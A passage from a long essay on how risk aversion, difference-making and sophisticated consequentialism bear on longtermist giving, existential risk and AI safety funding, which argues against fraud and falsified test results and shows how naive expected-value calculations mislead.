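| Value if the launch succeeds (m) | Highest acceptable risk, risk-neutral | With r(q) = q² | With r(½) = 1/6 |
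|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 24% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 97% |

Risk aversion matters when the gain is small, but when the gain is large, even a person near Buchak's limit accepts a probability of extinction that almost everybody would consider insane. A ceiling on utility would prevent this. If no future could be more than 1.1 times as good as the one without the launch, nobody should accept a risk above 9 per cent. But anyone who sets a ceiling has to accept the drawbacks of timidity.

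The choice of m matters more than the choice of risk function, and m is easy to exaggerate. Someone who expects a long and flourishing future even without powerful AI has already included most of that value in the baseline of 1, and extinction would destroy all of it. She therefore can't justify an enormous m just by pointing out how large the future with AI could be.

The example also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose m is 100, and a delay would cut the risk of failure from 20 to 10 per cent but reduce the value of success by one per cent. Launching now has an expected value of 80, and waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 99 = 89.1. So even a risk-neutral person who would accept a 98 per cent risk if this were her only chance should wait.

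### Whether the risk-averse should prefer extinction

Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to reach a more disturbing conclusion. He imagines a donor who can give to a charity that reduces extinction risk, give to one that works for a painless end to humanity, or do nothing. In the best possible future, ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years, which he values at 10¹⁹ units. In the worst, the same number suffer for the same time, which he values at −10¹⁹. The other possibilities are a middling future and extinction within a century, both worth very little by comparison. Pettigrew gives the best future a probability of one in 100,000, the worst future one in ten million, and extinction one in a hundred. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to the middling future. Either donation changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the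 other futures rise or fall in proportion.

A risk-neutral donor tries to prevent extinction, because doing so adds a hundred times as much probability to the best future as to the worst, for an expected gain of about a billion units. But if the donor's risk function is r(q) = qᵏ with k above 1.5, Pettigrew finds that she should help end humanity. An exponent of 1.5 represents only moderate caution, about enough for Sheila to prefer 35 species for certain to an even chance of 100. At that exponent, the best future gets a weight of about 3 in a hundred million and the worst about 15, so the worst counts nearly five times as much as the best even though it is a hundred times less likely.

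The result depends heavily on how likely the best future is. If the best future has a one per cent chance and is still a hundred times likelier than the worst, a donor has to be more cautious than r(q) = q² implies before she prefers extinction. Pettigrew does not endorse ending humanity. He expects many readers to take the argument as a refutation of either consequentialism or the longtermist's view of value, and stays neutral about which conclusion to draw.

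Pettigrew extends the argument to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. In his example, the leader of eight roped hikers has to choose between a dangerous climb to the summit and a safe descent, and has no time to ask the others. She knows that five would accept the danger and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should descend. He infers that anyone making a choice that might seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, even a bold donor might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

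Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the hikers example differently. They argue that the leader should avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent, whatever their attitudes to risk. This also explains why a doctor may carry out a risky but worthwhile procedure on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how cautious he is in general. They add that present choices affect which people will exist, and therefore whose attitudes to risk we should respect. In their example, a parent can have a child early, who would be cautious and have a risky life, or a different child later, who would be bold and have a safe but merely satisfactory life. Whichever child is born, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have had the other.

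Mogensen argues that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people each have a welfare level of 5, and a coin flip would raise one to 11 and reduce the other to 0. If both have the risk function r(q) = q², which weights a probability q of the better outcome by q², each values the flip at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 and would rather stay at 5. But Pettigrew applies the risk function to total welfare, which the flip is certain to raise from 10 to 11, so he would flip the coin against both people's wishes. To respect their wishes, a utilitarian would have to choose a total that she knows is lower. Mogensen adds that a person's expected welfare is arguably undefined if she might never exist, as is true of nearly everyone in the far future.

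These objections seriously weaken the claim that everyone should choose cautiously for the sake of future people. They do not apply to a donor who is risk-averse on her own account, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a practical objection that applies to her too. If she fears a long, miserable future, she could work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If that reduced the danger as much as extinction would, it would be the better option whatever her attitude to risk. The two also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. The realistic means they list are climate catastrophe, nuclear or biological weapons and dangerous AI, any of which might instead leave survivors in the kind of world she fears.

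### Whether risk aversion brings moderation

Pettigrew's donor shows that a cautious attitude can make extreme acts preferable, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case in which it makes haste preferable. Every civilization has a 70 per cent chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and a 30 per cent chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100. A person with r(q) = q² values this gamble at −2, slightly worse than extinction at 0. Humanity can end itself now, leaving another planet to face the same gamble, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent that gamble first. She values acting now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, so she prefers to act now even though waiting might prevent a gamble she dislikes. This is because waiting adds a middle outcome, worth 0, which takes more weight away from the best outcome than from the worst.

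Risk aversion can also make a person more willing to do harm. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a coercive measure would raise that to 90 per cent but make the surviving world permanently worse. A risk-neutral person accepts the measure if it destroys less than 11 per cent of that world's value. A risk-averse person with r(q) = q² accepts a loss of up to 21 per cent, because she gives more weight to extinction. If she were instead averse to the chance that her own act would fail or do harm, she might well refuse.

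## Aversion to making no difference or doing harm

Difference-making risk aversion is caution about the difference one's own act makes, rather than about how the world turns out. A person with this attitude compares the world if she acts with the world if she does nothing, and treats the difference as her own gain or loss. She prefers a certain gain to a gamble with the same average gain. She therefore dislikes acts that will probably achieve nothing, and is even more averse to acts that might do harm.

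*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Evie, with $1,000 to give. She thinks preventing human extinction is extraordinarily valuable, but the chance that her $1,000 will prevent it is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. If Evie is averse to making no difference, she gives the money to a global health charity. If she is instead averse to bad states of the world, that gives her no reason to avoid funding work to prevent extinction, and may give her an extra reason to support it.

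Evie might also dislike bets whose probabilities are unknown, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than from one that holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. If Evie shares this preference, she would avoid work on preventing extinction because nobody can measure its chance of success. She would object less to an equally small chance if good evidence supported the estimate.

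These attitudes also affect how donors divide their money. Suppose two charities each have an independent 50 per cent chance of doing no good. Splitting a gift between them cuts the chance of achieving nothing from 50 to 25 per cent, so a donor may prefer to split even if one charity has a higher expected value. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?*, Buchak argues that avoiding risk and avoiding ambiguity can each be a good reason to split.

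### Ten lives for certain, or a one per cent chance of 2,000

Suppose a donor can either save 10 lives for certain or take a one per cent chance of saving 2,000. The gamble saves 20 lives in expectation, but it has a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody. If she applies the risk function r(q) = q² to the difference she makes, she values the gamble at 0.01² × 2,000 = 0.2 lives and takes the certain 10. She would switch to the gamble only if its chance of success were above about 7 per cent.

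Suppose 1,000 donors face the same choice, and their gambles are independent. If they all play safe, they save 10,000 lives. If they all gamble, we would expect about ten to succeed, saving about 20,000 lives. There is about a 7 per cent chance that five or fewer succeed, in which case gambling saves no more lives than playing safe. The chance that they all fail is about one in 23,000.

Someone who applied the same cautious risk function to the donors' joint total would value the 1,000 gambles at about 16,000 lives, and would want everyone to gamble. But if each donor applies it to her own contribution, they all refuse, giving up 10,000 lives in expectation so that each can be sure of having saved ten.

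### The objection from benevolence

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion can't express pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when the first is better. In a simplified version of their main example, the world will be worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An act would swap the two values and add 1 to each, so the world would be worth 1 on heads and 11 on tails.

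Without the act, the world has an even chance of being worth 0 or 10, and with it, an even chance of being worth 1 or 11. The act makes the world at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, which decision theorists call stochastic dominance. But an agent who looks only at her own contribution sees an even chance of doing 9 units of harm or 11 units of good. With r(q) = q², she values that gamble at −4, so she refuses to act.

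The problem arises even without a fear of doing harm. In Greaves and colleagues' version, one option adds 10 whichever way the coin lands. The other adds nothing on heads, when the world is already worth 10, and slightly more than 20 on tails, when it is worth 0. The first option leaves the world worth 20 or 10, and the second leaves it worth 10 or slightly more than 20, so the second is better. But an agent whose utility is the square root of the difference she makes will choose the certain 10 as long as the other option adds less than 40 on tails.

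Several cautious people can also produce a result that is certain to be worse than another they could have chosen together. Suppose Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Their risky projects are linked so that exactly one would succeed. If both men choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives. If both are averse to making no difference, and the harm is small enough, they both choose the safe project, which also saves four lives in total but does the harm twice. Greaves and colleagues prove that agents who maximize the expected value of the same outcomes, and agree about the probabilities, always have an equilibrium that avoids such collectively worse results. They find that aversion to ambiguity about one's own contribution can also lead to these results.

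Rio and Renzo would avoid the problem if they cared about the difference they made together. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge this, but ask why the group should include only two people. Extending the group to everyone seems to lead back to caring about how the world turns out.

They don't claim that difference-making risk aversion is always immoral. They suspect it often comes from wanting one's own life to be meaningful. That wish is understandable, but it is odd for someone who seeks meaning by helping others to choose the option that helps those people less.

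### What can be said for the attitude

One defence appeals to responsibility. If the coin lands heads in the simplified example, people end up 9 units of value worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so they may be reluctant to perform the act even if they accept that it improves the world's prospects. This defence supports a special aversion to doing harm much better than an aversion to achieving nothing, because a donor whose sensible gamble fails has wronged nobody.

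Doubt about one's own estimates is a better reason to avoid long shots. The one per cent chance of saving 2,000 lives has a higher expected value than the certain 10 only if the true probability is above half a per cent, and few people can estimate a speculative project's chance of success that accurately. Donors can also share the same error. Suppose all 1,000 donors took their one per cent from the same analysis, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the analysis is worthless and none of the gambles can succeed. The expected total falls from 20,000 lives to 12,000, and there is now at least a 40 per cent chance that the donors save nobody. Someone who applied r(q) = q² to their joint total would value the gambles at about 6,000 lives and want every donor to choose the certain 10, even if she gave no weight to how many lives she saved herself.

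Difference-making risk aversion can also restrain naive expected-value maximization, but not reliably. An agent who applies r(q) = q² to her own contribution would refuse to start the war that kills a million people to cut extinction risk by 10⁻⁸, because she counts the benefit to 10¹⁶ future lives as (10⁻⁸)² × 10¹⁶, or one life. If she accepts Bostrom's larger figure of 10⁵² future lives, the benefit comes to 10³⁶ lives and she starts the war. She would also steal if the theft were sure to do more good than harm.

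### How it changes the ranking of causes

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which Laura Duffy wrote in 2023 for the research organization Rethink Priorities, scores charitable projects under several attitudes to risk. Duffy simulated the good that $1,000 would do through each project, measured in years of healthy human life, with adjustments for animals. For existential risk, she modelled two kinds of project, risky and conservative. The risky kind has a higher expected value than the conservative kind but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. She scored each kind twice, once assuming its effects last between 100 and 1,000 years and once assuming they last between 10,000 and 100,000 years.

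The scores below are powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and a score of −3 means the project is worse than doing nothing by more than 1,000 units. The units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Averse to bad states of the world | Averse to bad states and to ambiguity |
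|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential risk project, long-lasting effects | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative existential risk project, long-lasting effects | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky existential risk project, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative existential risk project, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

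Even mild aversion to making no difference or doing harm makes every existential risk project look worse than keeping the money. A risk-neutral donor would give up saving 10 lives for certain in exchange for a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Duffy finds that a donor who would need a 3 per cent chance should fund none of the projects. With a risk function of the form r(q) = qᵏ, this corresponds to a k of about 1.3, which is milder than the caution that led Pettigrew's donor to favour extinction.

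These negative scores depend on what counts as making a difference. The model behind that column gives a project credit only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Duffy also built a model that gives credit for lowering the probability of catastrophe. In that model, the conservative project with long-lasting effects scores 4 whether the donor's aversion to ambiguity is lower or higher, while the risky one falls to 3 with lower aversion and −5 with higher. Giving credit for lower probabilities seems more sensible, since a smoke alarm is worth fitting even if the house never catches fire. On that approach, cautious donors move towards safer projects within existential risk work rather than leaving it.

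Rethink Priorities warns that many of the inputs are guesses and that the analysis covers small donations made at a single time. The organization now uses a successor to this analysis to allocate grants from its Cross-Cause Fund, which launched in May 2026 and granted more than $700,000 in its first round, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the newer model's results can depend on the best few outcomes. In its example, a donor who cares only about humans, including those in the far future, has $10 million to give. If she is risk-neutral, the AI fund scores about 10³⁰ and GiveWell, which funds global health charities, scores about 20,000. The model allocates all the money to a biosecurity fund, which scores even higher than the AI fund. If she instead gives progressively less weight to outcomes above the 97.5th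 percentile, and none to those above the 99.9th, GiveWell's score falls by about one per cent, the AI fund's falls to −2.7 × 10³¹, and the model allocates all the money to GiveWell.

That adjustment reflects distrust of extreme estimates, which Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now treats separately from aversion to having no impact or doing harm. It also removes the best outcomes but keeps the worst at full weight, so a fund with large possible benefits and equally large possible harms always scores poorly. Someone who distrusts extreme estimates in general should discount both the best and worst outcomes.

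### AI safety work that might backfire

AI safety research could bring large benefits and large harms. A technique that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably might prevent a disaster. It would also make those systems more useful, which could attract investment and speed up work on more dangerous ones.

Suppose a team thinks its project has a 30 per cent chance of lowering extinction risk by one in 10,000, a 20 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount because it also speeds up AI capabilities, and a 50 per cent chance of having no effect. Overall, the project lowers extinction risk by one in 100,000. Anyone who cares only about whether humanity survives should want it to go ahead, however risk-averse they are, because it makes the better of two outcomes more likely.

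A team averse to doing harm may still refuse. If it applies r(q) = q² to its own contribution, the harm counts for 0.36 and the benefit for only 0.09. But if the project is already under way and the team regards carrying on as doing nothing, then stopping becomes the gamble. Stopping has a 30 per cent chance of losing the benefit, which now counts for 0.51, and a 20 per cent chance of avoiding the harm, which counts for 0.04. So a team with the same beliefs and attitude to risk would refuse to start the project and, once it had started, refuse to stop. Greaves and colleagues note that if "doing nothing" cannot be defined coherently, that is an objection to attitudes that rely on it.

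The odds alone can justify caution. The team's case rests on a gap of ten percentage points between two guesses, and people tend to be optimistic about their own work. If the true figures are 25 and 25, the project does no good on average. A bad intervention can also damage the prospects of related ones, as Rethink Priorities points out. It suggests that this may matter most for AI grantmakers, because many groups are trying to influence policy in the same places. Its model doesn't separate projects that become less likely to succeed as funding grows from projects that become more likely to backfire, so donors can't use it to tell when more money for AI safety would start to do harm.

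The team may also have better options than going ahead or giving up. If it withheld the results most useful for capabilities, the chance of harm might fall from 20 to 5 per cent and the chance of benefit from 30 to 25 per cent. That would double the expected reduction in extinction risk, so even a risk-neutral team should withhold them.

Suppose independent reviewers give a project a 30 per cent chance of benefit and a 2 per cent chance of harm, and nobody can think of a better one. If a team still refuses to run it because it couldn't bear to have made things worse, it is mostly protecting its own record. The team can check this by asking whether it would want another team to run the same project at the same odds. If it would, its objection isn't about the danger to the world. A team that believes it is wrong to impose even a small risk of catastrophe on people who haven't agreed to it should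 object to the other team's project too.

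## Naive and sophisticated consequentialism

A person who works out the value of each act before choosing may find that a large enough benefit justifies theft, whatever her attitude to risk. Sophisticated consequentialists hold that outcomes determine whether an act is right, but they deny that people should usually choose acts by estimating outcomes.

### A standard and a method

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, drew this distinction in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that even if general happiness is the ultimate standard of right and wrong, people may produce more of it by acting from other motives, such as affection for their friends. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord gave the example of a man who wants a happy life and asks himself every morning which cereal would make him happiest, and then whether chewing it more slowly would help. He will probably end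 up less happy than someone who just eats breakfast.

R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), divided moral thought into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they weigh consequences to decide which principles to adopt and what to do when principles conflict. An archangel with perfect knowledge and no bias could always think at the critical level. People are short of time and information and easily deceive themselves, so Hare thought they should stay at the intuitive level most of the time.

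The term "sophisticated consequentialist" comes from a 1984 article by Peter Railton. His example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife, Linda, and makes an extra trip to see her when she is low. The fare would have done more good as a donation to Oxfam. But a man always ready to put Oxfam first would be a worse husband, and would probably do less good over his lifetime. Juan's character may therefore be the best he could have, even though it sometimes leads him to do something that isn't the best act. He still counts as a consequentialist because he would change how he lives if he came to believe that it did more harm than good.

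A firm rule against stealing can work in the same way. The institute director who considers taking ten million dollars could refuse because she has such a rule, and she could have it because people without one usually cause more harm.

### Judging rules and character by their effects

Ord extends this idea into "global consequentialism", the subject of his doctoral thesis. We can ask which act, rule, motive, character trait or law would lead to the best outcome. Consequentialists have traditionally concentrated on acts, deontologists on rules, and virtue ethicists on character. Ord thinks we should judge all of these by their effects, so a trait counts as a virtue if it reliably leads to better outcomes.

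Ord acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that deontologists and virtue ethicists have not accepted this. They may agree with him about which traits are virtues but think he is wrong about why. Global consequentialism also gives two answers to some questions. Juan's trip was not the best act, but it came from the best trait, and the theory has no way to combine the two verdicts.

For everyday decisions, Ord recommends following common-sense morality. Rules that have lasted for thousands of years have often survived because they work, even if the reasons people give for them are wrong. Someone with a new moral idea should discuss it with friends and colleagues and listen to critics, because most new moral ideas are mistaken. Ord makes exceptions for two of his own ideas, neither of which requires breaking an existing rule: that living morally includes donating to the charities that achieve the most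 per dollar, and that existential risk is among the most important problems people now face.

### Over-optimization

Ord also thinks that maximizing is the wrong aim. Suppose someone can save 1 life, 99 lives or 100 lives. If only the best act is right, saving 1 and saving 99 are both wrong, but Ord thinks the difference that matters is between saving 1 and saving 99. He prefers scalar consequentialism, on which acts are better or worse in proportion to their outcomes, with no line between the best act and the rest. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that effective altruists should aim to "do most of the good" they can.

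Under scalar consequentialism, an altruist who can save a hundred lives has a reason, but no obligation, to save the hundredth. The altruist can easily forgo that last one per cent when it is a single life. But one per cent of Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives is 10¹⁴ lives, and a scalar consequentialist who takes that figure at face value has a very strong reason to lie to save them.

Ord's other argument against maximizing is that pursuing one goal to the limit sacrifices other things of value. He imagines a graph with effort toward a single goal, such as total happiness, on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis. If value means happiness alone, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens as the best opportunities run out. If value includes other things too, such as freedom, the curve climbs at first but eventually falls, because near the limit the person sacrifices a lot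 of freedom for a little more happiness. Similarly, a runner who cares only about her times may get the fastest time possible by wrecking her career and friendships.

Some invented figures show how sharply total value can fall when someone maximizes a single goal. Suppose she pursues the goal with intensity x, between 0 and 1. She achieves a fraction 2x − x² of the goal and destroys a fraction x⁴ of everything else of value, which matters as much as the goal does. At half intensity she achieves 75 per cent of the goal and destroys 6 per cent of everything else. At 0.9 she achieves 99 per cent and destroys 66 per cent. At full intensity she achieves 100 per cent and destroys everything else, so gaining the last 1 per cent of the goal destroys another 34 per cent of everything else. She does best overall at an intensity of about 0.59, where she achieves 83 per cent of the goal.

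This gives anyone who is unsure of her values a reason to stop short of the limit. Ord thinks people who are certain of their values have a reason too, because they need to cooperate with people who disagree. In one of his examples, two friends are about to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns. If they talk first, they can agree to give the $2,000 to a charity they both support instead. Someone who will sacrifice anything for her own goal is a poor partner for agreements like that.

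The argument works well against people who give up more and more for smaller and smaller gains, but less well against fraud. A naive maximizer may see a fraud that promises billions of dollars for her cause as one of the best opportunities available, and she would still commit it if she eased off maximizing by ten per cent. Ord's account of character applies more directly to her.

### Character as a multiplier

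Ord models character as a number that multiplies the good a person's work would otherwise do. In the interview he suggested that this number mostly lies between −1 and 1, with perhaps a 3 for someone exceptionally virtuous. A negative number means the person's projects do harm, for instance because she takes too many risks or tramples over people. The number varies far less than the effectiveness of charities, which differed by a factor of about 10,000 in the health data that first impressed him.

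Suppose one project would do 1 unit of good and another 1,000 if their leaders had a multiplier of 1. With a more typical multiplier of 0.4, the projects do 0.4 and 400 units of good, and with −0.2, they do 0.2 and 200 units of harm. The same difference in character changes the result by 0.6 units in the small project and 600 in the large one, so a person's character matters more when her plans are larger. Ord thinks people should be especially careful about anyone who plans to do good by first acquiring money or power, since she could use either for almost anything.

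The model is only an illustration. Ord had used a range of −5 to 5 in a talk a few months earlier, and nobody knows how often a leader's character makes a large project harmful. The model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the size of the plan, which may not be true if auditors or a board can stop the leader. But it does give people a reason not to put a would-be fraudster in charge of a large project, even if her first fraud would do some good, because she will have many more opportunities to commit fraud.

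### Prudence, and doing without a maximum

Richard Chappell's *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* keeps maximization as the aim but denies that explicit calculation is the best way to pursue it. He argues that people get closer to the true expected value when they constrain their calculations with reliable rules, such as a rule against fraud.

One critic replied online by citing Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, on which $100 spent on AI safety could do as much good as saving a trillion lives. The critic asked to see the calculation that gave FTX's fraud a negative expected value. Chappell answered that high stakes make it more important to choose means prudently, and that the critic was treating a naive calculation as the true measure of expected value. The critic was right that Chappell had no calculation to offer. But demanding one assumes that it would be reliable. Chappell denies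 this, and estimates in favour of harmful acts tend to be too high.

David Manheim questions whether effective altruists need to maximize at all. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism, which Nielsen called inherently maximizing, has two parts: working out how to do the most good with given resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. Manheim points out that only the first part mentions maximizing. He would like altruism to resemble exercise, which most people should do and very few should try to maximize. He argues that when people don't know exactly what they are aiming for, moderate effort usually helps, but extreme effort can make things worse.

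A reader objected that the best projects do far more good than merely good ones, so people who stop searching early will miss most of the available benefit. Manheim thinks the movement could reasonably spend one per cent of its giving on searching for the best projects, or even ten, but not half. His view reduces the pressure to break rules for the cause, but it is not a reason to keep them. Someone content to do a lot of good, rather than the most possible, might still think that fraud would achieve it.

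### Whether a consequentialist can keep a rule

Someone who follows a rule for the sake of its effects seems to have no reason left to follow it if she finds a case where breaking it would do more good.

The usual reply is that she can't reliably recognize such cases. Suppose an official faces 100 occasions in her career when breaking a rule seems to do more good than following it. On 20 of them, breaking it would do 3 units more good, and on each of the other 80 it would do 1 unit of harm. If she breaks the rule every time, she does 20 units of net harm, and knowing why the rule exists doesn't help her pick out the 20.

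This reply needs more support when the stakes are as high as extinction. If each success did a million units of good and each failure still did only one unit of harm, she should break the rule every time. The reply works only if the failures are enormously harmful too. In AI strategy they may well be, because a fraud that came to light could discredit the people trying to prevent a catastrophe. But a consequentialist has to argue for that rather than assume it.

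Being willing to break a rule also has drawbacks, even for someone who never breaks it. People lend money to a person, or rely on her test results, because they expect her to be honest even when dishonesty would benefit her. They have less reason to rely on someone who decides each time whether to be honest.

J. J. C. Smart, himself a utilitarian, raised a different objection, calling it "rule worship" to obey a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. But the people who most need rules seldom know this, however sure they feel. A pilot flying through cloud may feel certain that her plane is level while the instruments show it banking. It is reasonable for her to trust the instruments because she knows that a pilot's sense of balance often fails in cloud. Someone under pressure who feels certain that a lie would help has a similar reason to distrust that feeling.

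This supports a strong but not absolute presumption in favour of the rule. Hare allowed critical thinking to override an ordinary principle, and Juan would change his habits if he had good enough evidence. A sophisticated consequentialist can still insist that people argue for exceptions before they are tempted and in front of critics. A rule that no benefit could ever outweigh would need authority that doesn't depend on its consequences.

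The remaining objection is that consequentialists who advise people not to calculate seem either to disbelieve their own theory or to be hiding it. Ord suspects that Bankman-Fried took the advice this way. He may have thought that consequentialists talked about rules because it was good public relations, and then went back to calculating. Sidgwick gave some grounds for the objection. He held that an act could be right if someone did it in secret, even though it would be wrong to recommend it openly, and that utilitarians should keep this doctrine fairly quiet. Bernard Williams called such views "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors.

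The charge of not believing the theory is easier to answer than the charge of secrecy. An insomniac can believe both that she needs sleep and that trying to sleep keeps her awake, and she can say so to anyone. Ord adds that every moral theory needs the distinction between a standard and a method. If someone who could read a person's brain threatened to make others suffer whenever she used a particular method to decide, she ought to use a different one, whatever her theory.

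Sidgwick's secret exceptions are harder to dismiss, because some acts might do good only if they stayed secret. A sophisticated consequentialist can reply that secrecy shuts out critics who might have caught her mistake, and that people stop believing a group's public promises once they suspect it of making private exceptions. Both replies are about effects, so they won't satisfy someone who thinks a secret lie is wrong even when it has no bad effects. In practice, people who started with firm rules may also slide back into calculating consequences, as Ellison's account of her years at Alameda suggests.

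### Whom people trust

If people trust someone less for being willing to harm a few to help many, consequentialists have a further reason not to be willing to. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) tested for this loss of trust in four online studies with 2,086 participants. They distinguished endorsing instrumental harm, such as killing one person to save several, from endorsing impartial beneficence, which means giving everyone's wellbeing equal weight.

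In one instrumental harm case, a woman named Amy could identify a life-saving vaccine by injecting lab assistants with test substances, but one person would die. In one impartiality case, she could give $500 to her grandson for car repairs or to a charity that provides polio vaccinations. In three of the studies, participants learned what another person thought Amy should do, and why, and then rated that person. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much lower they rated people who gave the consequentialist answer. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

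| Participants | Morality and trustworthiness: harm | Morality and trustworthiness: impartiality | Suitability as a friend: harm | Suitability as a friend: impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 953 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 485 | 1.49 | 0.04 | 1.35 | 0.39 |
| 456 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Participants harshly judged people who endorsed harm, but were much less bothered by people who put strangers before family. They considered these people disloyal and less suitable as friends or spouses, but only slightly less moral, if at all. The remaining study, with 192 participants and only impartiality cases, did find that trust in someone who chose to help strangers was 0.37 standard deviations lower. In that study and the largest one, participants thought such a person would make a better political leader, while the other two studies found no clear difference on this question.

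The effect was smaller when money was at stake. In the largest study, participants could send up to 30 cents to the person they had read about. The experimenters doubled this amount, and the recipient decided how much to return. Participants sent an average of 20 cents to people who rejected the harm and 17 cents to people who endorsed it. That gap came entirely from the vaccine case, not from a second case about pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. In another study, participants chose whether to cooperate with the person in a game where each player could gain by betraying the other. In the instrumental harm case, 73 per cent cooperated with someone who had rejected the harm and 57 per cent with someone who had endorsed it. In the impartiality cases, the other person's answer made almost no difference to how participants played either game.

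Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, found that trust depends heavily on whether people agree with each other. They asked participants whether a doctor in a military hospital should divert leaking gas from a room full of patients towards a single soldier. Participants then decided how many of ten credits to entrust to partners who had answered the same question. Those who favoured diverting the gas entrusted about 2.7 more credits to partners who agreed with them than to partners who didn't, and those who opposed it entrusted about 1.5 more. Most participants favoured diverting the gas, so on average participants entrusted more to partners who favoured it than to partners who opposed it. The researchers excluded 470 of the 1,400 people they recruited, mostly for failing a comprehension question that may have been confusing, but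 including them made little difference to the results.

Bostyn and colleagues point out that people also trusted those like themselves in the three studies in the table, where most participants happened to reject the harm. An exception in Everett's original 2016 experiments also fits this pattern. Participants put more trust in someone who favoured killing a wounded soldier at his request, to spare him torture, than in someone who would leave him to be captured.

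People who reject harm may not deserve the extra trust they receive. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (2018) reports that participants considered such people more trustworthy, but that they were no more trustworthy than others in an economic game. Everett and colleagues also found no evidence that they were more cooperative.

Someone who endorses fraud for the sake of AI safety would probably lose most people's trust, because most people would reject the fraud. This is an inference, since these experiments were about killing and injury rather than fraud, and involved strangers and very small sums. In Everett's 2018 studies, the people who rejected the harm said that killing is simply wrong. None of them gave the sophisticated consequentialist's reason, that refusing usually has better effects, and someone who did might earn less trust.

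### When breaking a rule seems to help

Suppose an AI safety worker is testing a company's new model and becomes convinced that it is dangerous. Her results are ambiguous, but she thinks the company would delay the release if she faked worse ones.

A sophisticated consequentialist would tell her not to fake the result. She may be unable to show that her estimate is wrong in this case, but she knows that committed people under pressure often feel this sure and turn out to be wrong. Her results are also useful only if other people can assume that she hasn't faked them. She can test her reasoning by imagining that every tester who felt equally sure also faked results, including those who would fake reassuring ones because they think delay leads to deaths.

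In such conflicts, Ord advises looking for alternatives that get most of the value without the violation. She could report the ambiguous result and her worries about it, ask for more tests, refuse to approve the release, or take her concerns to the board or a regulator. She doesn't have to defer to every rule. If a confidentiality agreement stops her from warning a regulator about a serious danger, she can challenge it openly and find out whether the law already allows an exception. A company's rule against talking to regulators doesn't have the long record of preventing harm that the rule against faking evidence has.

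A tester might refuse to fake a result and later learn that faking it would have prevented a catastrophe. Faking it would then have been the right act by the consequentialist standard, even though a tester with the best character would have refused.

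## Why calculations in favour of harmful acts tend to be wrong

After FTX collapsed, some commenters on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, argued that fraud had a positive expected value if it paid for AI safety research. One wrote that classical utilitarianism, combined with longtermism and a belief that dangerous AI will arrive fairly soon, unavoidably endorses widespread fraud to fund this research. The commenter meant this as a reason for the movement to reject pure utilitarianism. A reader of *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* was similarly "pretty sure" that many utilitarians who correct their estimates for bias would still steal to fund AI safety.

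The argument for stealing to fund research is that preventing extinction is worth an enormous amount, research makes extinction less likely, and stolen money pays for research. It seems stronger if AI may end the world within 20 or 30 years, because a thief would then have less time to get caught and honest fundraisers would have less time to raise the money.

### What the fraud calculation leaves out

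Suppose honest donors will give AI safety $10 billion over the next decade, and a fraud would add $1 billion. If someone discovers the fraud, a court returns the stolen billion to its owners, and donors who no longer trust the field withhold $2 billion of what they would have given. The fraud then raises expected funding only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. If donors would withhold $5 billion, the chance has to be below one in six.

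These limits are the same whether a dollar of research saves one life or a trillion, because the stakes multiply the field's losses as well as its gains. The commenters applied the full stakes to the value of extra research but treated exposure as an ordinary business risk.

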